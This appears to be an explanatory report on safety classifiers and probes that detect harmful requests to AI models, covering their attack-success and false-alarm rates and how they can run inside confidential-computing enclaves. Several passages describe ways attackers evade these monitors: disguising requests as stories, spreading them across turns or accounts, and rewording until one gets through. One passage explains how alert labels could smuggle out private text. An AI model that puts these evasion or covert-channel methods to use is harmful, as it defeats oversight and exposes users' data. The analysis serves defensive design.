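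The evidence for better protection is weaker. One serious attack in 198,000 queries is the lowest rate in the table, but with so few successes the true rate could easily be several times higher. No tester found a method that worked on all eight questions against the final system. Experts outside the paid programme found such methods against the two-classifier version, using automated tools and considerable effort.

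The new system refuses 0.050% of live requests, about a third fewer than the older design, which refused 0.073% when the researchers rebuilt it for this comparison. Anthropic compares the new rate with the 0.38% from its first paper, which makes the improvement look sevenfold.

The 0.050% figure for the final system comes from a month of traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, beginning on 1 December 2025. The probe sent about 5.5% of this traffic to the classifier. The test was a shadow deployment, which normally means that a system scores live traffic without acting on the scores.

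Cunningham and colleagues tested the probe alone on about 7,000 stored attacks by human testers, and about 1.4% succeeded. A determined attacker would probably succeed more often, because stored attacks cannot adapt to a new defence. The paper does not give a detection rate for live traffic, because nobody knows how many harmful requests it contained.

### Google DeepMind's results

In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) trained probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Their work informed the probes that Google now uses in Gemini. The researchers examined only prompts, and compared their chosen probe with Gemini 2.5 Flash, a full language model instructed to act as a monitor.

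| Test | Probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| **False alarms** | | |
| Ordinary short coding prompts | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| Harmless questions about security | 6.7% | 14.1% |
| Harmless security conversations over several turns | 11.5% | 19.7% |
| **Missed attacks** | | |
| Short attacks | 8.6% | 8.6% |
| Attacks inside very long prompts | 3.0% | 6.1% |
| Attacks that build up over several turns | 26.3% | 13.5% |
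| Attacks that another model disguised as stories | 42.5% | 20.7% |

The probe detected 91.4% of short attacks, as many as the language model did, at less than one ten-thousandth of the cost. It did much worse when the attacker hid the purpose of the request. The researchers say that their techniques do not greatly reduce the success of attacks that adapt to the defence.

The long prompts averaged more than 900,000 tokens, mostly harmless code, with the harmful request in one place. A simple probe that averaged its scores over the whole prompt missed 99% of these attacks because the harmless code diluted the signal. Taking only the highest score avoids the dilution, but a long prompt gives the probe many more chances to score harmless text too high. One such probe raised false alarms on 13.6% of harmless long prompts. The chosen probe averages scores over windows of ten tokens and uses the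 highest average, which cut false alarms on those prompts to 1.2%.

Combining the probe with a language model worked best, making fewer weighted errors than either one alone, although the margins of uncertainty were wide. The service uses the probe's result when its score is very high or very low and sends the other prompts, around 8%, to Gemini 2.5 Flash.

### Why most flags can be wrong

Harmful requests are rare, so false flags can outnumber correct ones, as with alerts from a DPU monitor. Suppose a service receives a million requests, 100 of them harmful. Its classifier detects 95% of the harmful requests and wrongly flags 0.1% of the others, producing 95 correct flags and about 1,000 false ones. A further check that keeps 90% of the correct flags and 2% of the false ones leaves about 86 correct flags and 20 false ones.

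| | Harmful requests | Harmless requests | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| All requests | 100 | 999,900 | – |
| Flagged by the classifier | 95 | About 1,000 | 8.7% |
| Still flagged after the further check | About 86 | 20 | 81% |

The further check makes the flags far more reliable but misses nine or ten more harmful requests. The flags' reliability also depends on how common harmful requests are. If ten requests in a million were harmful instead of 100, only about 30% of the final flags would be right.

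The two-stage approach also depends on the stages making different mistakes. If both mistook a note about an overdose for a request about poisons, the second stage would not remove the false flag. Cunningham and colleagues found that a separate classifier's scores were less closely related to the probe's than to those of another separate classifier, which helps explain why pairing a classifier with the probe worked better.

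The same arithmetic applies to Anthropic's live test, which refused 0.05% of traffic, or 500 requests per million. If 100 of every million requests were harmful, at most a fifth of those refusals could have been correct.

Accuracy, the share of all judgements that are right, is a poor measure of a classifier when harmful requests are rare. In the example above, a program that never flagged anything would be 99.99% accurate. Anthropic reported 96% accuracy in preliminary tests of a classifier for nuclear-related conversations, developed with the US government. A classifier that wrongly flagged 4% of ordinary traffic would produce about 40,000 false flags per million requests. The company says early data from real conversations suggests that its classifier works well, but a false-alarm rate on ordinary traffic would be more informative.

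False alarms also add up across classifiers. Anthropic can run several at once, each detecting a different kind of harm. Ten classifiers that each wrongly flagged a different 0.1% of requests would together wrongly flag 1%. Instead of refusing a flagged request, the service can add instructions to the system prompt that steer the model towards a safer answer, which does less damage when the flag is wrong.

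The hospital should expect nearly all flags on its own traffic to be wrong, because its users are mostly staff and its notes often mention drugs, infections and poisonings. The published false-alarm rates come from very different traffic, so the hospital should test any classifier on text like its own before letting it block summaries.

### What hardware adds

Classifiers and probes are ordinary software in the path between the user and the model. The chips in the hospital's server do not score prompts for harm, but they can prevent others from reading or altering the scoring program while it runs, and can attest which program started.

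A probe has to run inside the TEE because it needs the model's activations, which are in protected GPU memory. A separate classifier can run in its own confidential virtual machine, as long as the link between the two machines is encrypted and attested.

The measurement also has to cover the classifier's settings, or an administrator could raise the threshold so high that the classifier never flagged anything. It has to cover any written policy the classifier reads, too. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) presents two open-weight classifiers that read the developer's policy each time they judge a text, so changing one sentence of the policy could change what they flag without altering their weights.

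Anthropic has raised the idea of enforcing the check at a lower level, in the loader that decrypts prompts in its private inference design. The loader could require a signature from a safety classifier before running the model, so an intruder in the rest of the serving software could no longer skip the classifier. A signature on the prompt alone would not cover the answer, so the service would need another check as the model writes.

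*On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance*, an essay from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies risks from advanced AI, suggests that governments might prevent misuse without anyone collecting users' chats if they required such checks as part of the process that runs the model. The essay treats the loss of privacy in the name of AI governance as one of the worst possible failures. Tetali similarly argues that attestation and confidential computing can support both safety and privacy, and that safety does not require broad access to user data.

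### Policing requests that the provider cannot read

Private inference makes ordinary misuse monitoring impossible, because the developer's staff can no longer read suspicious conversations. The developer has three main options: run a classifier in the TEE that releases only a verdict, run one that releases any conversation it flags, or do without monitoring.

| | Verdict only | Conversation released after a flag | No monitoring |
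|---|---|---|---|
| What leaves the TEE | A label | The label and the text | Nothing extra |
| Cost of a false flag | A refusal or a mark against the account | Someone reads an innocent person's text | None |
| Can the developer confirm misuse? | Only if the customer shares the text | Yes | No |
| What privacy depends on | The code that limits the label | The rule for releasing text | The serving code alone |

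Without monitoring, the model's own training is the main barrier to misuse. Kramár and colleagues consider current training methods too weak to make models refuse harmful requests reliably. The hospital might accept that risk for a model that only summarises notes for its staff, but the developer of a model that could help with a biological weapon is unlikely to accept it.

Releasing flagged conversations gives the developer the best evidence. But in the earlier example, releasing every conversation the classifier flagged would expose about 1,000 innocent conversations along with 95 harmful ones. Releasing only those still flagged after the further check would expose 20 innocent conversations along with about 86 harmful ones. If the hospital's traffic contained no attacks, every released conversation would belong to an innocent patient.

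*Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) describes Private Safety Processing, OpenAI's system for business customers, in which automated systems examine the text and send OpenAI only the category and severity of an alert. The customer gets the full alert. OpenAI can restrict an account based on the category and severity, and a customer who wants to appeal can choose to share the text.

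This keeps innocent text private from OpenAI's staff, but it burdens customers whom the system flags by mistake. If OpenAI restricted the hospital's account over a note about a rare infection, the hospital might have to disclose the note or find another way to persuade OpenAI that it had done nothing wrong.

The one exception is images flagged as apparent child sexual abuse, which OpenAI keeps for its staff to review because US law requires it to report such images. This applies even to customers whose other data the company does not store. The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention* adds that the system does not cover ChatGPT's consumer plans.

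Anthropic also sends flags to the customer. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* says that many businesses, especially regulated ones, wanted their own staff to review suspicious activity because rules often limit who may see the material. This works well when the customer is the victim, such as when an outsider uses an employee's stolen credentials, but badly when the customer is the attacker and can ignore the flag.

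Neither announcement mentions attestation. OpenAI says some customers' text may sit on OpenAI's servers, encrypted with keys its staff do not have, but the announcement does not explain how the automated systems read it. Some program has to decrypt the text to examine it, and if that program runs outside an attested TEE, the hospital is relying on OpenAI's internal controls. OpenAI's private inference pilot could remove this reliance if the safety system also runs in an attested TEE. 凤凰网 describes the pilot and the safety system as separate components of the same business offering.

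### How much a verdict reveals

A label is much smaller than a conversation, but it still discloses information. If the categories include self-harm, a flag on a hospital's request suggests a patient's condition. A reader may also take the label too seriously. With the classifier in the example, more than nine in ten flagged requests are harmless, so a request labeled "biological weapons, high severity" would usually be innocent.

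A dishonest developer could also use the label to smuggle out text. With eight categories and four levels of severity, each alert has one of 32 values, so it can carry 5 bits. A classifier that raised an alert on every request could encode a patient's name in a series of labels that had nothing to do with risk. A thousand alerts would carry 5,000 bits, or about 625 characters.

The measured code can limit this by allowing only a fixed set of labels and a maximum number of alerts. At ten alerts a day, the same scheme could carry only 50 bits, about six characters, plus anything their timing revealed. The limit would also hide some real attacks from the developer on a busy day. A developer could let the TEE keep refusing harmful requests after the alert limit is reached, since a refusal doesn't require a message to the developer.

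When a classifier stops an answer halfway, the host sees less encrypted data than usual, which can reveal that the classifier flagged the answer even if no alert is sent. The service could hide this by padding short answers to a standard length, but this would add traffic.

### Attacks spread across requests and accounts

A classifier that scores each exchange separately can miss an attack that a longer record would expose. An attacker can reword a blocked request until one version gets through. If each version has a 1% chance of getting through, the chance that at least one of 300 versions does is about 95%.

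The TEE could count flags for each account and raise an alert at, say, 20. This doesn't require storing text, but an attacker with 100 accounts could make three attempts from each and stay well below the limit. The TEE could not reliably keep this count in services such as Apple's and Meta's, which hide who sends each request.

Counting also fails when no single request is flagged. The Next Web reports an example in which several requests each look like ordinary research but together suggest preparation for a cyberattack. A monitor needs the content of the earlier requests to find the connection, but a private service is designed to avoid keeping that content.

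Anthropic therefore says it is not enough to analyse each interaction separately and then discard the data, and gives this as the reason for its 30-day storage rule, which many customers found hard to accept. The newer scheme lets customers store the data themselves, and automated systems search a rolling window of it for signs such as stolen credentials or attempts to develop cyber or biological weapons.

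Anthropic planned to introduce the scheme in phases from autumn 2026. Until it was ready, eligible customers could use Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 with no data stored. The company was evidently willing to accept weaker detection for those customers in the meantime.

When customers control where their data is stored, it is easier to find patterns within one customer's traffic than across many customers. Suppose an attacker spreads a project over accounts at five companies. Each company holds part of the evidence and has no reason to see the rest. To detect the project, the developer's automated systems would have to compare data from all five, which might breach the privacy each was promised. Sending only labels to a central system would keep the text private, but the system cannot use labels to connect requests that each looked harmless.

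As a possible compromise, a TEE could let the developer search across accounts without its staff reading the text. The service would encrypt old requests and release the key only to an attested monitoring program, which would compare them and send out limited alerts. But the TEE would then protect a large archive instead of one conversation at a time, so a stolen signing key or a flaw in the monitor would expose far more. Keeping the archive would also remove much of the benefit of not storing requests.

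Help Net Security's *Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* reports that eight members of a financial-sector security group worked with Anthropic on who should hold the data and keys, what automated review may see, and when a person may look. A hospital would need to settle the same questions in its contract, since a signed hardware report does not cover them.

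### Who may change the classifier

Developers need to update their classifiers often because attackers keep finding new ways to disguise harmful requests. But a developer could also use an update to make a weapons classifier flag political opinions as well, perhaps under government pressure. In a system that releases flagged text, lowering the threshold for flagging could turn misuse monitoring into surveillance. If the classifier flagged 10% of requests instead of 0.1%, about 100,000 conversations per million would leave the TEE.

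Publishing the classifier would let outsiders check it, but it would also let attackers test disguises on their own computers until one worked. If the classifier stays secret, outsiders can tell from its hash only that it has changed, not how. Even with the weights, they could not tell what a probe or classifier flags just by inspecting them. They would have to test it on many examples, and could still miss a hidden trigger, as they could in the main model.

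A more practical design separates the classifier from the release program, the code that controls what leaves the TEE. The developer could update the classifier freely and keep its weights private. Reviewers would inspect the release program, which would be small, with a fixed list of labels and a limit on alerts. A bad classifier could still refuse too many requests or use up the alerts, but it could not send out whole conversations. The release program would change rarely enough for reviewers to read each version.

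This depends on whether customers can examine the release program, and such audits are optional in the white paper by Anthropic and Pattern Labs. The independent key servers that Anthropic is exploring would let an outsider refuse a release program that disclosed too much. The hospital could also run an open-weight classifier on its own machines before sending anything to the developer. It would then control the classifier's rules, but the developer would have no reason to rely on the classifier to guard against a dishonest customer.
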